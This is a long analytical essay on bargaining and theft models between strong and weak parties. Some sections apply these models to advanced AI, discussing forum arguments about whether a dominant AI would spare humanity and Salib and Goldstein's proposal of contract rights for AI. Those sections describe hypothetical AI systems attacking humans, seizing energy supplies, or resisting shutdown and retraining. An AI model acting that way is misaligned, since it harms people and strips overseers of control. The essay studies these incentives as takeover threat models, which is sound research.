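Muthoo (2002), in *A Model of the Origins of Basic Property Rights*, asks when two such players could make property secure without anyone to enforce it. In each round, both players decide how much to work and then whether to try to steal what the other has produced. Fighting does no direct damage, and a fight may end with no winner. The main damage occurs before any fight, because a player who expects to lose part of his crop grows less. In Muthoo's equilibrium, two identical players never fight, but they still work less than they would if their property were secure, because a player who grew more would become worth robbing.

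A stronger thief can end up with less, because potential victims grow less when theft is more likely to succeed. In a simplified version, a player who would grow 100 units in safety grows only 100(1 − p) if a thief succeeds with probability p. The thief then expects to steal 100p(1 − p) units. That is 25 at p = 0.5 but only 9 at p = 0.9, because the victim then grows only 10.

Now let the strong player be a poor farmer who would grow 20 in safety, and let the weak one grow 100. Half of a safe crop's value goes on the effort of growing it, so safety alone is worth 10 to the strong player and 50 to the weak one. If the strong player's thefts succeed half the time and the weak player's a tenth of the time, the payoffs per round are:

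| | Strong player | Weak player | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft is possible | 33.1 | 14.3 | 47.4 |
| Property is secure | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Property is secure and the weak player pays 29.4 | 39.4 | 20.6 | 60 |

Secure property would raise the players' combined payoff by 12.6, but the strong player would lose 23.1 and so won't agree to it. For this reason, Muthoo doubts that the prisoner's dilemma describes life without law, since in that game everyone gains from peace. The weak player can solve the problem by paying tribute. If the two split the gain evenly, he hands over 29.4 per round and each is 6.3 better off.

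Nobody enforces the tribute, so both players must prefer the deal to a return to theft. In this example, some tribute works if δ is at least 0.5, but the even split works only above about 0.75. Between those values, the strong player is more tempted to break the deal, so the weak player has to pay him more to keep it. At δ = 0.6, the tribute rises to 33.1. Impatience gets the strong player better terms here, though in bargaining it usually gets a player worse ones.

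If a wall cut the strong player's success rate from 50% to 10%, the weak player could expect 42.3 without any agreement, and the evenly negotiated tribute would fall from 29.4 to 7.4. The minimum discount factor would stay at 0.5, just as better defence leaves it unchanged in the theft game with free attempts. The wall mainly moves wealth from the strong player to the weak one. A wall that stopped theft completely would remove the need for an agreement.

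Muthoo also concludes that making a strong player stronger can help secure property, whereas making a weak player stronger can endanger it. A player wants peace more when his opponent is stronger, and a thief who is already very strong gains little from more strength because his victim would produce so little. This holds in the simplified version, but the benefit is small. With two equally good farmers and no tribute, the threshold is 0.50 when each succeeds in 30% of thefts. If one of them improves to 50%, his threshold rises to 0.98. A further improvement to 69% lowers it only to 0.91, so peace is still much harder than between players of equal strength.

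### Avoiding the strong

The weak can sometimes protect themselves by keeping away from the strong. Foley, Smead and colleagues (2021) simulated this in *Avoiding the Bullies*, using a population of 20 agents over a million rounds. In each round, every agent chooses another to visit, and the two contest a resource by playing "hawk" (aggressive) or "dove" (deferential). Two doves get 0.6 each. If a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 1 and the dove gets 0.4. If both play hawk, the higher-ranked agent gets f and the other gets nothing, so a larger f gives the strong a greater advantage.

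The agents learn by trial and error, becoming more likely to repeat choices of host and behaviors that earned high payoffs. They can also act differently as hosts and as visitors, so they can avoid fights by following a convention. Under an ownership norm, hosts play hawk and visitors play dove, while a host-guest norm reverses these roles.

When agents met at random, one of these conventions took hold as long as f was below 0.4. Above that, the top-ranked agent began to play hawk everywhere, because giving way to another hawk earns 0.4 and fighting it earns f. As f rose, more agents became bullies, and at around 0.7 the convention collapsed. The top half of the ranking then always played hawk and the bottom half always played dove.

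When agents could choose whom to visit, bullies still appeared at f = 0.4, but the convention survived at every value of f. Pure hawks never made up more than about a fifth of the population. Agents learned not to visit anyone who would beat them, so the top-ranked agent had no guests. The lower-ranked agents earned more than the bullies because they received more visitors. A host who gives way to five visitors gets 2 from them, plus up to 1 from his own visit, while a bully with no guests gets only what he takes when visiting others.

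In a final version, rank depended on past earnings, and the agents went through cycles. A popular host grew rich and rose in rank, became aggressive, lost his visitors and sank again. Over the long run, all agents earned the same. The cycles led to some fights between hawks as agents found out who had become dangerous. These fights made up about 11% of meetings, compared with 31% when meetings were random.

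Foley and colleagues conclude that the weak can contain bullies without forming a coalition, or even talking to each other. Their simulation supports this for a rather mild kind of bullying. An agent can decide whom to visit but can't refuse a visitor, so bullies still take the larger share when they visit others. Hosts prosper anyway because every visit leaves them with at least 0.4 if they give way. If each aggressive visitor left the host 0.4 worse off instead, a host with five of them would lose 2, and being popular would be harmful. Agents in this model also lose nothing by avoiding a bully, since there is always someone else to visit, whereas a worker in a town with one employer has no such choice.

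The model also assumes that bullies can't use their position to change the rules or stop others from leaving. Foley and colleagues accept that this matters, and suggest that slow-changing social ties may explain why the rich often stay rich. Rosokha, Lyu and colleagues (2024) examined a related problem in theory and in an experiment, using a game in which players win political power in a contest and divide the benefits of cooperation according to that power. Cooperation broke down rapidly when whoever already held power had an advantage in the next contest.

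### Dividing the gains

A block protects what the weak player already has, but it doesn't settle how the two divide what they produce together. Suppose a joint project would yield 100 per round. Without a deal, the strong player could earn 40 elsewhere and the weak one 10. A deal that gives each at least that much leaves neither worse off, so the weak player might get anything from 10 to 60. If they split the gain of 50 evenly, as Muthoo's players do, the strong one gets 65 and the weak one 35. If the strong one can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, the weak one gets barely more than 10.

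The threat of theft worsens the weak player's terms even if nobody steals. Suppose that without a deal the strong player could also raid the weak one, taking 8 from it and destroying another 2. Their fallback payoffs would be 48 and 0, and an even split of the gain from a deal would give them 74 and 26. Blocking the raids restores the division of 65 and 35, which gives the weak player 9 more per round.

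The remaining difference between 65 and 35 comes entirely from what each player could earn elsewhere, which a second employer could change but a lock can't. If a second employer offered the weak player 30, an even split of the smaller gain would give him 45. Avoiding a partner works the same way, because it is only as good as the next-best partner.

The division also depends on how much war would destroy. Garfinkel and Skaperdas consider two armed sides that each get what they could expect from war plus half of what they save by not fighting. If the stronger side would win 75% of the time and war would destroy a tenth of the output, it gets 72.5%. If war would destroy half, it gets 62.5%, because the two sides save more by not fighting and split that saving equally. This rule also makes arms less useful in bargaining. If war would destroy half of the output, two equal sides with 100 units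 each and m = 1 would each spend 33 on arms, compared with 50 if they divided everything by their chances of winning.

A strong player who pushes his partner's share as low as possible gives the partner less reason to be honest. Suppose the weak player could gain 20 once by cheating on the project and would then earn 10 a round elsewhere. With a share of 35, cheating would lose him 25 in every later round, so he stays honest if δ is at least 0.44. With a share of 15, he would lose only 5 a round, and the threshold rises to 0.80. If both players have a δ of 0.7, the strong one has to offer about 18.6 to keep the weak one honest, even if the strong one has all the bargaining power.

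Blocking can take this protection away. If the strong player installs controls that reduce the weak player's gain from cheating from 20 to 5, an offer of about 12.1 is enough to keep the weak player honest. The project is as secure as before, but the weak player is 6.5 per round worse off.

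## Arguments for fair dealing by the strong

In these models, strong players refrain from stealing when it isn't worthwhile or when the weak have something to sell. Neither condition protects people who can't resist or retaliate and have little to offer. Philosophers have long asked what such people can expect from the strong, and some writers on AI now ask what humans could expect if AI were the stronger side.

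### Creatures too weak to resist

David Hume, in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), imagined a species of rational creatures living among people, but so much weaker in body and mind that they could never resist or make anyone regret mistreating them. He thought common humanity would require people to treat these creatures gently, but that people would owe them no justice. The creatures would also have no property, because they could keep things only while people let them.

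Hume believed that rules of justice exist because they are useful. When two people are roughly equal, each gives up the chance to rob the other and gets safety in return. Hume then imagined creatures too weak to threaten anyone. They have no safety to offer, so the strong would gain nothing by giving up the chance to take their property. He concluded that we would owe such creatures gentle treatment but not justice, and he thought people stood in this position towards animals. He added that Europeans had imagined themselves to be in it towards Native Americans, and had then stopped treating them even humanely. Gentle treatment is therefore weak protection, since the strong decide both how gentle to be and who counts as helpless.

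If cooperation rests on mutual advantage, it is hard to give the strong a reason to deal fairly with the weak. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups James Buchanan, who based the social contract on an agreement to disarm, with other "Hobbesian" thinkers who start from self-interest. It contrasts them with John Rawls and Thomas Scanlon, who assume that people want to live by rules they can justify to everyone. That assumption protects the weak, but it gives a strong player who doesn't care about justifying himself no reason to deal fairly.

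A good lock would let Hume's creatures keep their possessions without anyone's permission, even if they remained harmless. But it would not make people keep promises to them, because a lock stops people from taking things but not from withholding what they promised.

### Masters and slaves

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier argued that people serve their own interests by being the kind who keep fair bargains, even when cheating on a particular bargain would gain them more. Others will make deals with such people and avoid cheats, provided they can roughly tell the two apart.

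Gauthier used a story about masters and slaves to ask which bargains such a person would keep. The masters spend heavily on guards and whips. If they freed the slaves and the slaves kept serving them voluntarily, the masters would save that money and the slaves would escape the beatings. Both would be better off, so it looks like a bargain rational people should accept.

A made-up example shows what is wrong with it. Suppose the slaves produce 100 per round, all of which the masters take. The masters spend 30 on guards and 20 on food for the slaves, who also suffer beatings that are as bad for them as losing 15. Ending the coercion would save 45 in total, which the two sides could split evenly. On their own, the slaves could have produced 80 and the masters 10.

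| Arrangement | Masters | Slaves or former slaves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slavery | 50 | 5 | 55 |
| Voluntary service, bargaining from slavery | 72.5 | 27.5 | 100 |
| Each side on its own | 10 | 80 | 90 |
| Working together, bargaining from independence | 15 | 85 | 100 |

Gauthier answers that the former slaves wouldn't keep the bargain in the second row. The masters contribute mainly by ending their coercion, and once the guards are gone, the former slaves have no reason to keep handing over most of what they produce.

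Gauthier's prediction is less certain in a repeated game. If the masters could bring the guards back within one round, a former slave who stopped paying would get 100 once and 5 in every later round. Paying is then worthwhile if δ is at least 72.5/95, or about 0.76. In Muthoo's model of property, players pay tribute out of the same kind of fear. Gauthier's prediction therefore fits best when the masters can't easily restore slavery, for example because the former slaves have acquired weapons or moved behind a defensible border. Keeping idle guards on the payroll would preserve the threat but use up most of the saving.

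Gauthier ruled out bargains like this one by requiring people to start from a position that they hadn't gained by harming each other. This requirement, which he called the "Lockean proviso" after John Locke, forbids making other people worse off, except where this is necessary to avoid becoming worse off oneself. *Right Constraints?* (Lehning, 1990) explains that "worse off" means worse off than the others could have expected to be if you had been absent. Enslaving someone therefore violates the proviso, but failing to help him doesn't. In the example, the two sides would have to bargain from independence, and the former slaves would get 85 instead of 27.5.

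The main objection is that a self-interested master has no reason to accept the proviso. The slaves can resolve to reject every bargain that starts from slavery, but the masters can equally resolve to accept no other kind. Each resolution would benefit the side that made it if the other side believed it and gave way, so something other than self-interest has to favour the slaves' resolution. Koons (1994), who criticises Gauthier's defence of the proviso, treats the choice of a standard of fairness as a coordination problem, in which people gain by settling on the same rule but more than one rule might do.

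The comparison with absence also has odd results. Suppose a strong fisherman would catch 60 fish a week alone on a lake, but catches only 40 because a weaker man fishes there too. He could argue that he is allowed to seize 20 of the other man's fish because this only restores what he would have had alone.

The proviso also binds only people who intend to cooperate. A settler might earn 15 per round by trading with a village but 20 by driving the villagers off their land. He then doesn't want to cooperate with them, so Gauthier's theory doesn't protect them from him and they are no safer than Hume's creatures.

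Blocking can secure much of what the proviso requires, even if no one accepts the proviso. If the slaves could have stopped every attempt to capture them, the masters would have had only the 10 they could produce themselves, and the two sides would have had to bargain from independence. Blocking would also protect the villagers, even if they had nothing the settler wanted to buy.

### The chance of meeting someone stronger

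A strong player may not know whether it is the strongest. Several writers on AI forums have argued that this uncertainty gives it a selfish reason to treat the weak well, since it may one day meet someone stronger who will judge it by its record. They mostly hope the argument would persuade a very capable AI to spare humanity.

In a simple version, civilisations discover one another in order of strength. Each can share with the weaker one it finds, which leaves both with 2, or exploit it, which gives the stronger one 3 and the weaker one 0. A civilisation in the middle of the ranking gets a total of 3 if every civilisation exploits (3 from the one below and 0 from the one above), and 4 if every civilisation shares (2 from each meeting).

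Civilisations can sustain sharing with the rule "treat others at least as well as they treated those weaker than themselves". A civilisation that exploits a well-behaved neighbour gains 1 now and loses 2 when a stronger one arrives. The threat of punishment is credible because the punisher gets 3 instead of 2 by exploiting a culprit. But applying the rule takes a lot of information. If B exploited A because A had exploited someone else, B kept to the rule, so a stronger civilisation that finds B has to know A's history too.

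Universal exploitation is also an equilibrium, and sharing is one only if a later meeting with a stronger civilisation is likely enough. If the probability of that meeting is p, sharing is worth 2 + 2p and exploiting is worth 3, so p must be at least one half. The scheme also fails if everyone knows which civilisation is the strongest. The strongest has nobody to fear, so it exploits the second strongest even if the second strongest has a good record. The second strongest then gains nothing from a good record, and cooperation unravels down the ranking as it does backwards from a known last round.

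One supporter of the idea simulated a version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma in which players can die. A player's points also serve as its power and affect its later payoffs. All players know who has attacked whom. The cooperative strategies never betray first, except against players who have betrayed a peaceful one. In most runs, many cooperative players survived and nearly all aggressive ones died. Occasionally the only survivor was an "opportunist", which copied the last move of stronger players and always betrayed weaker ones.

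The simulation suggests that a shared record of aggression can protect the weak, but it assumes the most doubtful part of the argument, which is that cooperative players already agree on what counts as aggression and refuse to cooperate with aggressors. The author called it a minimal first version that still needed proper analysis, and a commenter asked why agents would choose this standard over any other. The opportunist also wins occasionally, so a player who cares mostly about ending up alone at the top might accept the low odds of winning.

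The value of a good record to a strong player depends on three quantities. Suppose there is a 0.001 chance of ever meeting someone stronger, a 0.1 chance that the stronger party takes the record into account, and a stake (the difference between good and bad treatment) of 1,000. A good record is then worth 0.001 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 0.1. If exploiting the weak brings 1, the strong player exploits them. If the stake is 100,000, the good record is worth 10 and the strong player should behave well. The two options are equal at a stake of 10,000.

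All of these numbers are invented, and nobody knows how to estimate the real ones. A large enough stake also makes almost any precaution look worthwhile, including exploitation. Some stronger strangers might ignore records and attack whoever looks weak. If meeting one of them were equally likely, and the resources gained by exploitation raised the chance of surviving the meeting by 0.1, exploitation would also be worth 10 at the higher stake, and the two effects would cancel.

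Delay further reduces the value of a good record. If the meeting is 100 rounds away, a record worth 10 then is worth about 3.7 now at δ = 0.99 and about 0.06 at δ = 0.95. Only a very patient player would give up 1 today for it.

Critics on the forums made similar points. One compared the strong player to a lion deciding whether to eat gazelles. The lion sees no dragons on the plain, and warnings about invisible ones won't save the gazelles. Lions that take the warnings seriously may also have fewer young than lions that don't.

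The defender of the argument replied that an AI planning for millions of years can't take seeing no other civilisations as proof that no stronger one exists. The universe is about 13.8 billion years old, and an AI from Earth would have to be confident that nothing older or faster-growing will ever reach it. This is a fair reply to an AI that claims certainty, but it doesn't show that the chance of such an encounter is large enough to affect the AI's decision. The defender also conceded that a strong AI could ignore the rule if life is very rare or if the expansion of the universe keeps civilisations apart.

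A second group of objections was that an alliance that includes the weak has to protect and monitor them, and some members may never contribute as much as they use. The reply was that a very strong AI could leave humanity a small protected area while giving up very little. That seems plausible for a single planet, though less so for an AI that applies the same rule to every weak creature it meets. Another critic imagined two equally strong civilisations, one that makes room for the weak and one that seizes everything it can, and doubted that the generous one would win when they met.

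Critics also asked who would enforce the arrangement between parties of very different strength. The defender suggested that agents who help others would receive more trust and resources, and that investigators and cryptographic proofs could expose those who lied about their past. These tools would have to work against agents with a strong incentive to fake a good record, and they don't yet exist in the form the argument requires.

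The strong could also choose a narrower rule, such as cooperating only with civilisations above a certain level of power. The defender answered that an even stronger judge could set the level just above them. But that judge could instead use a standard that the strong would meet and humans wouldn't, such as the ability to travel between stars. The argument protects humans only if the judges count them among the weak whose treatment matters. People who accept the argument would also have to ask how a stronger judge would view their own treatment of animals.

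This argument holds even if no one can block a betrayal, but defences make it more persuasive. If the weak could stop 95% of exploitation, the strong would gain 0.05 from trying instead of 1, and even the smaller expected benefit of 0.1 from a good record would deter them. This works only if the strong player remains vulnerable itself. If it could also stop 95% of what a stronger stranger might do, the benefit of a good record would fall to 0.005, less than the gain from exploitation. The same happens in the theft game when attempts are free.

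### Why people don't trade with ants

The weak are better off if the strong want something from them. *We don't trade with ants* (Grace, 2023) discusses a common reply to the hope that advanced AI would trade with people. The reply is that people don't trade with ants because ants have nothing to offer and people could take anything they did have.

Grace thinks this is broadly wrong. Ants could do many useful jobs, such as cleaning places that people can't reach, but people can't explain the job to them or agree on a payment. The obstacle is communication, and an AI could talk to people. Trade includes work as well as objects, so a party with few possessions may still have something to sell.

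The comparison shows that trade is possible despite great inequality, but not that the strong side would choose it over force. Being useful can even endanger the weak, since masters want slaves for their work. Grace's point best supports fair dealing with the weak when force would spoil what they offer, as with careful or inventive work that is hard to supervise.

Commenters on the essay disagreed about how long an AI would need people. One argued that an AI with no concern for human welfare would phase people out as soon as it could, and that it could do so by the time it was strong enough to take control. Another replied that AI systems at the time depended on people for everything, and that nobody had explained how an AI would end this dependence. In the long run, however, trade protects people only if the dependence lasts or replacing them stays expensive.

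The threat of losing a valuable partner can be enough to sustain trade even when betrayal is possible. But a strong player who can seize the partner's whole stock, or force the partner to work, loses little when voluntary trade ends. If those options are blocked, the strong player can get what the partner has only by trading for it.

### Contracts between humans and AI systems

Salib and Goldstein (2026), a law professor and a philosopher, make a more detailed case for trade in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They propose giving advanced AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies already can. Their proposal covers AI systems whose goals differ from those of humans and that are powerful enough to do great harm, but not powerful enough to fight humanity without risk.

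In their model, humans and AI systems each get 3,000 if they leave each other alone and 1,000 if both attack. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. This is an ordinary prisoner's dilemma on a larger scale. Attacks by humans include switching an AI off or retraining it to have different goals, and attacks by an AI include anything that permanently takes power away from humans. Threatening the AI with legal penalties changes little, because it already expects its owners to shut it down.

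Salib and Goldstein first consider a law that protects AI systems only from the worst treatment, such as deletion. This is close to the gentle usage that Hume thought people would owe his creatures. Suppose that under this law, an AI that obeys an exploitative owner gets 1,500 and the owner gets 3,500. The AI then prefers obeying to going to war, which would give it 1,000. But if the owner became kinder and left it alone, the AI would do better to attack, because it would get 5,000 instead of 3,000.

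This arrangement also depends on the payoffs. If a lone attacker gets 3,999 instead of 5,000, an obedient AI has to receive more than 1,000 of that, leaving the owner with less than the 3,000 he could get by leaving the AI alone. No level of protection then produces the same result. Humans could also repeal the protection when it became burdensome. Salib and Goldstein cite factory farming as a sign of how little people will give up for creatures that can suffer but cannot bargain.

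A contract not to attack each other would be worthless, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce small contracts. If an AI designed a vaccine in return for computing time, for example, a court could order the buyer to pay. In the model, each side earns 3 from an honest exchange, so after 1,667 exchanges each has earned more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking.

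That calculation ignores discounting. Salib and Goldstein write that including it would generally just mean that more exchanges were needed, but that is true only for very patient players. A payoff of 3 per round for ever is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. At δ = 0.99, it is worth at most 300, however long the trade lasts. The requirement is easier to meet when trade is frequent. With one exchange a day, a daily discount factor of 0.9994 means giving next year about 80% of the weight of this year, which many people and companies would do. Larger exchanges also lower the required δ, to 0.94 at 300 per round.

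The model also assumes that an attack replaces everything the attacker has earned so far. If attackers kept their past earnings, those earnings would not affect the decision to attack. Deterring an attack would then require at least 1,667 more exchanges ahead at every point, even without discounting.

Even when trade is worth more than attacking, whether a side should trade depends on how likely the other is to trade. If the other side is going to attack, attacking back brings 1,000 and trading brings nothing, so mutual attack remains an equilibrium. When trade is worth 6,000, a side should trade only if there is at least a 50% chance that the other will too. When trade is worth 10,000, a chance of about 17% is enough. Contracts barely more valuable than war would therefore do little to reassure two sides that fear each other.

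Contract law protects the parties against withholding, since a court can compel payment. It does not stop an all-out attack, so Salib and Goldstein rely on the value of future trade to prevent one. Blocking attacks would reduce how much trade and patience are needed to prevent them. The following table assumes that an attacker who fails gets nothing, then or later.

| Chance that an attack works | Expected payoff from attacking | Exchanges needed without discounting | Trade is worth more if δ is above |
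|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 1,667 | 0.9994 |
| 0.1 | 500 | 167 | 0.994 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 17 | 0.94 |
| 0.001 | 5 | 2 | 0.4 |

*Beyond Control*, a forum post that supports Salib and Goldstein's proposal, warns that relying on guardrails and enforced alignment may be dangerously unstable, and presents rights as a more robust path to safety. The table suggests that rights would work well with some kinds of control. A barrier that only prevents an AI from attacking makes peaceful trade more attractive to it. Retraining or deleting the AI, however, counts as an attack in Salib and Goldstein's model. An AI would also need protection from its owners, which is harder to provide while they control the computers it runs on.

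Trade can continue only while humans have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that humans could still have something to sell even if AI systems became better at every job. They give the example of a lawyer who could do her own tax return in half an hour but would lose $500 in legal fees. She pays an accountant $300 to do it instead, although the accountant takes longer. Similarly, an AI short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers so that it could use the chips for something more valuable.

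The argument fails if people use up the resource the AI is short of. People can live without advanced chips but not without energy. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI limited by energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and leave people without any. One possible remedy they mention is a system that would automatically destroy resources the AI wanted if it took over. This would remove the gain from a successful attack, but it wouldn't save the victims if the AI attacked anyway.

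An AI's payoff from attacking might also grow faster than the value of trade. Salib and Goldstein say that mutually beneficial trade avoids the danger that one side will attack before the other becomes too strong. That is true only if the value of trade grows along with the value of attacking. Suppose future trade is worth 6,000 to an AI, and its payoff from attacking rises from 5,000 to 7,000 as it becomes more capable. It will then attack, and humans who see this coming have the same reason to strike early as the declining state in Powell's model of war.

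In the 2024 version of their paper, Salib and Goldstein wrote that some advanced AI systems would probably have goals that humans don't want. The 2026 version describes this as the default. The change makes the problem look more common, but it doesn't make trade a better solution. Mohseni's bargaining model gives less reason for hope about trade, because it assumes that AI systems will come to need people less. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how long human work will stay valuable to AI systems, which neither model can settle.

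Enforceable contracts also depend on a court that can compel both sides. A court can take money from a company because the state is stronger than the company. If AI systems became stronger than the state, people could collect a debt from an AI only if it chose to pay, and, like Hume's creatures, they would keep their property only as long as the stronger party allowed it. Salib and Goldstein's proposal is therefore most useful while courts can still enforce judgments against AI systems.

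## Laboratory experiments with people and language models

The models in the earlier sections assume that players work out what serves their interests and act on it. Economists and psychologists test this by paying volunteers according to how they play. In some of these experiments every betrayal succeeds, and the victim can only retaliate. In others an attack can fail, so they test blocking more directly.

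### Patience and the fear of betrayal

Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled the raw data from 15 papers on the prisoner's dilemma, covering 2,415 people and 157,170 choices. In the repeated games, a random draw after each round decided whether the pair would play another round, so the discount factor δ was the chance of continuing. People played a series of these games, usually with a new partner each time. A choice to betray always took effect, and the only protection against it was the threat of retaliation later in the same game.

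The table shows their estimates of how many people cooperate in the first round, for payoffs of T = 1.5, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.5.

| Experience | δ = 0.105 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.895 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First game | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| Seventh game | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| Fifteenth game | 20% | 50% | 81% |

Beginners hardly respond to the chance of another round, but by their fifteenth game they cooperate four times as much when the game is likely to last longer. Inexperience probably explains why experiments in the late 1970s and early 1980s found only a modest effect, since their participants played just one game under each set of conditions.

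Both the ordinary threshold and the risk-dominance threshold, which also depends on the loss from being betrayed, help predict who cooperates. By the fifteenth game, 17% of people cooperated in the first round when δ was below the ordinary threshold and 53% when it was above. For the risk-dominance threshold, the figures were 20% and 63%. When δ was between the two thresholds, people cooperated about as rarely as in a single-round game. Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude that measures based on risk dominance predict cooperation better, though many people still betray above that threshold.

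In one of their own experiments, volunteers wrote a full strategy for a game in which betrayal was very tempting, with T = 3.57, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −1.86. The ordinary threshold for these payoffs is 0.72 and the risk-dominance threshold is 0.82.

| δ | Thresholds that δ exceeds | Always betray | Grim trigger or tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Neither | 53% | 11% |
| 0.75 | Ordinary only | 47% | 20% |
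| 0.9 | Both | 14% | 56% |
| 0.95 | Both | 22% | 31% |

Passing only the ordinary threshold made little difference, but passing both thresholds made a large difference. The last row covers only 36 people, so the apparent decline in retaliation at 0.95 may be due to chance.

These strategies suggest that many people do retaliate, as the theory requires. Breitmoser argues instead that after the first round, most experienced players choose partly at random. Dal Bó and Fréchette reply that once people have played a few games, five simple strategies, including grim trigger and tit-for-tat, exactly match 84% of play in games that last more than one round.

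The loss from being betrayed seems to matter a lot. In two treatments, δ was 0.875, well above the ordinary threshold for each. With mutual cooperation worth 1 and mutual betrayal worth 0, the victim of a betrayal lost 0.33 in the first treatment and 3.5 in the second. By the seventh game, 86% of people in the first treatment cooperated in the opening round, compared with about a third in the second treatment. The temptation to betray was also slightly larger in the second treatment, but the main difference was the victim's loss. For cooperation to be worthwhile, a player had to believe that the partner was at least 5% likely to cooperate in the first treatment and at least 35% likely in the second.

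A shield reduces this loss, so the comparison supports the idea that blocking betrayal helps people who don't yet trust each other. The evidence is indirect because the experimenters changed the payoffs rather than giving players a shield that stopped some attempts at betrayal. Players therefore didn't have to decide how much to trust a shield.

### Spending on attack and defence

*Revisiting the form and function of conflict* (De Dreu and Gross, 2019) describes a contest between an attacker and a defender that can be used to study attacks that can fail. Both start with the same amount of money and decide at the same time how much to spend on the conflict. If the attacker spends more, he takes whatever the defender has left. If the defender spends at least as much, the attack fails and each keeps what they didn't spend. The defender can't retaliate or take anything from the attacker.

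Neither player can settle on a fixed amount, because an attacker wants to attack when the defender is unprepared and save money otherwise, while a defender wants to spend only when an attack is coming. In *Costly Peace and Wasteful Conflict*, Reddmann, Pliskin and colleagues (2024) calculate how self-interested players would behave if each started with 20. Attackers would spend 5 on average and attack 60% of the time. Defenders would spend 7 on average and almost never leave themselves undefended.

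In this equilibrium, the attacker expects to finish with 20, the same as if he never attacked, because his expected winnings only cover what he spends. The defender expects to finish with 8. A perfect block that cost nothing would therefore raise the defender's expected payoff by 12 and leave the attacker's unchanged.

Teams of volunteers did even worse at attacking than this kind of theory predicts. In *In-Group Defense, Out-Group Aggression, and Coordination Failures in Intergroup Conflict*, De Dreu, Gross and colleagues divided 276 people into groups of six, three attackers against three defenders. Everyone received 20 experimental euros per round and chose how much to put into their team's fund for attack or defence. If the attackers outspent the defenders, they split the money the defenders had left. Each group played five rounds under these basic rules and five under a variation.

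Under the basic rules, defenders spent about 10.6 each, slightly more than the predicted 9.8. Attackers spent less than the predicted 10.2, but the paper's figures for the shortfall are inconsistent. The stated difference implies they spent about 7.7, while the test statistic and standard error imply about 4.9. Attackers won 22.5% of the time, below the predicted 32%.

On either spending figure, attacking lost money on average. Even if the defenders had spent nothing in the rounds they lost, attackers would have won 20 each in 22.5% of rounds, an average of only 4.5 per round. The defenders spent more than half of their money on blocking attacks and still lost more than one round in five.

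The variations suggest that attacks failed partly because the attackers coordinated poorly. In one experiment, with 144 people, team members could pay 1 to take 3 from a teammate. This punishment made attackers contribute more, and the share who gave nothing fell from 23% to 13%, but they won no more often. In another, with 132 people, team members chose one after another and could see what the earlier ones had given. Attackers then won 35% of the time, compared with 20% when everyone chose at once.

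De Dreu and colleagues conclude that attackers mainly lacked coordination. Attackers can waste a large contribution if their teammates hold back in the same round, while defenders have a reason to contribute steadily. Defenders may therefore be able to block attacks by disrupting the attackers' leadership or communication, as well as by spending more on protection. The higher success rate comes from only 22 groups, so its exact value is uncertain.

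Giving attackers a productive alternative can also reduce conflict. In Reddmann and colleagues' experiment, players could invest in production as well as conflict, and those who invested at least a set amount in production received a larger fixed reward. This made attacks costlier without blocking them, since money spent on an attack couldn't go into production. People spent less on conflict than they did without this option, but they continued to attack, and defenders had to divert money from production to protection.

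This worked less well when production required a large investment. Attacks continued, and the attackers finished further ahead of the defenders. In the model, this happens because defenders then don't have enough resources to both produce and defend themselves fully. Poor defenders might therefore need protection before a new economic opportunity helps them much.

Anderton (1997), in *An Experimental Test of a Predator-Prey Model of Conflict*, varied how well weapons work to test Grossman and Kim's model, which predicts that nobody attacks if defence is effective enough. Over eight periods, players moved towards the predicted outcomes, mostly in the first few periods. People can apparently learn when defence makes attacking pointless without working through the mathematics.

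### Producers, predators and a common defence

In *Anarchy in the Laboratory (and the Role of the State)*, Duffy and Kim (2003) tested what happens when one person sets the level of defence for everyone. They recruited 63 students at the University of Pittsburgh. In three sessions without a government, ten players chose in each of 30 rounds whether to be producers or predators. Producers also chose how much of their time to spend on defence, and the average of their choices determined how well all of them were protected. The instructions used neutral words such as "Type A" and "Action 1" in place of predation and defence.

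Three other sessions had an eleventh player, who acted as a government. At the start of each round, this player announced how much time every producer would have to spend on defence. The others then decided whether to produce or steal. The government player earned the same as a producer and so had a reason to protect producers.

| Last ten rounds | Predicted without a government | Observed without a government | Predicted with a government | Observed with a government |
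|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predators out of ten | 7 | 7.5 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Producers' time spent on defence | 70% | 56% | 80% | 79% |

Producers without a government spent too little on defence. In the last ten rounds of one session, they spent an average of 29% on it, and an average of 8.5 of the ten players were predators. Twice in that session everyone chose to steal, so there was nothing to take and nobody earned anything.

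With a government, theft almost disappeared. Going by Duffy and Kim's figures, average real-money earnings in the last ten rounds roughly doubled, from about $0.59 to $1.16 per player per round. But if nobody had stolen or spent time on defence, each player would have earned $6. The government's protection cost the group about four fifths of what it could have produced.

Defence only partly blocked theft, since a thief could still take something from a well-defended producer. It worked because stealing earned less than producing. If everyone else produced and spent 80% of their time on defence, a player could earn $1.20 by producing or $0.93 by stealing. This made it unnecessary to find and punish particular thieves, which players had no way to do.

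Duffy and Kim's design doesn't show whether the government had to compel producers to defend themselves. Everyone also knew what to expect from the government's announcement, which may have helped them coordinate. To separate these effects, Duffy and Kim suggest testing a government that can only recommend a level of defence.

Letting people organise may not be enough to make them cooperate. In *Anarchy, Groups, and Conflict* (2012), volunteers could use their resources to earn money, plunder others or protect themselves. Allowing them to form groups and pool these resources did not increase cooperation, and may have made conflict worse. The groups could use their pooled resources to plunder as well as to defend themselves, whereas Duffy and Kim's government could only defend.

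### When protection weakens

In Duffy and Kim's experiment, all three government players also tried, on their own initiative, lowering defence to 70% once defence at 80% had stopped most of the theft. They later said they had hoped to reduce defence gradually to zero while the other players kept producing, so that everyone would earn more.

The experimenters reduced defence slightly eight times in total, and the number of predators rose to between four and eight out of ten. With defence at 70%, a player whose companions all produced could earn $2.26 by stealing and $1.80 by producing. The reduction had made theft worthwhile again, and people stole despite the earlier rounds of peace.

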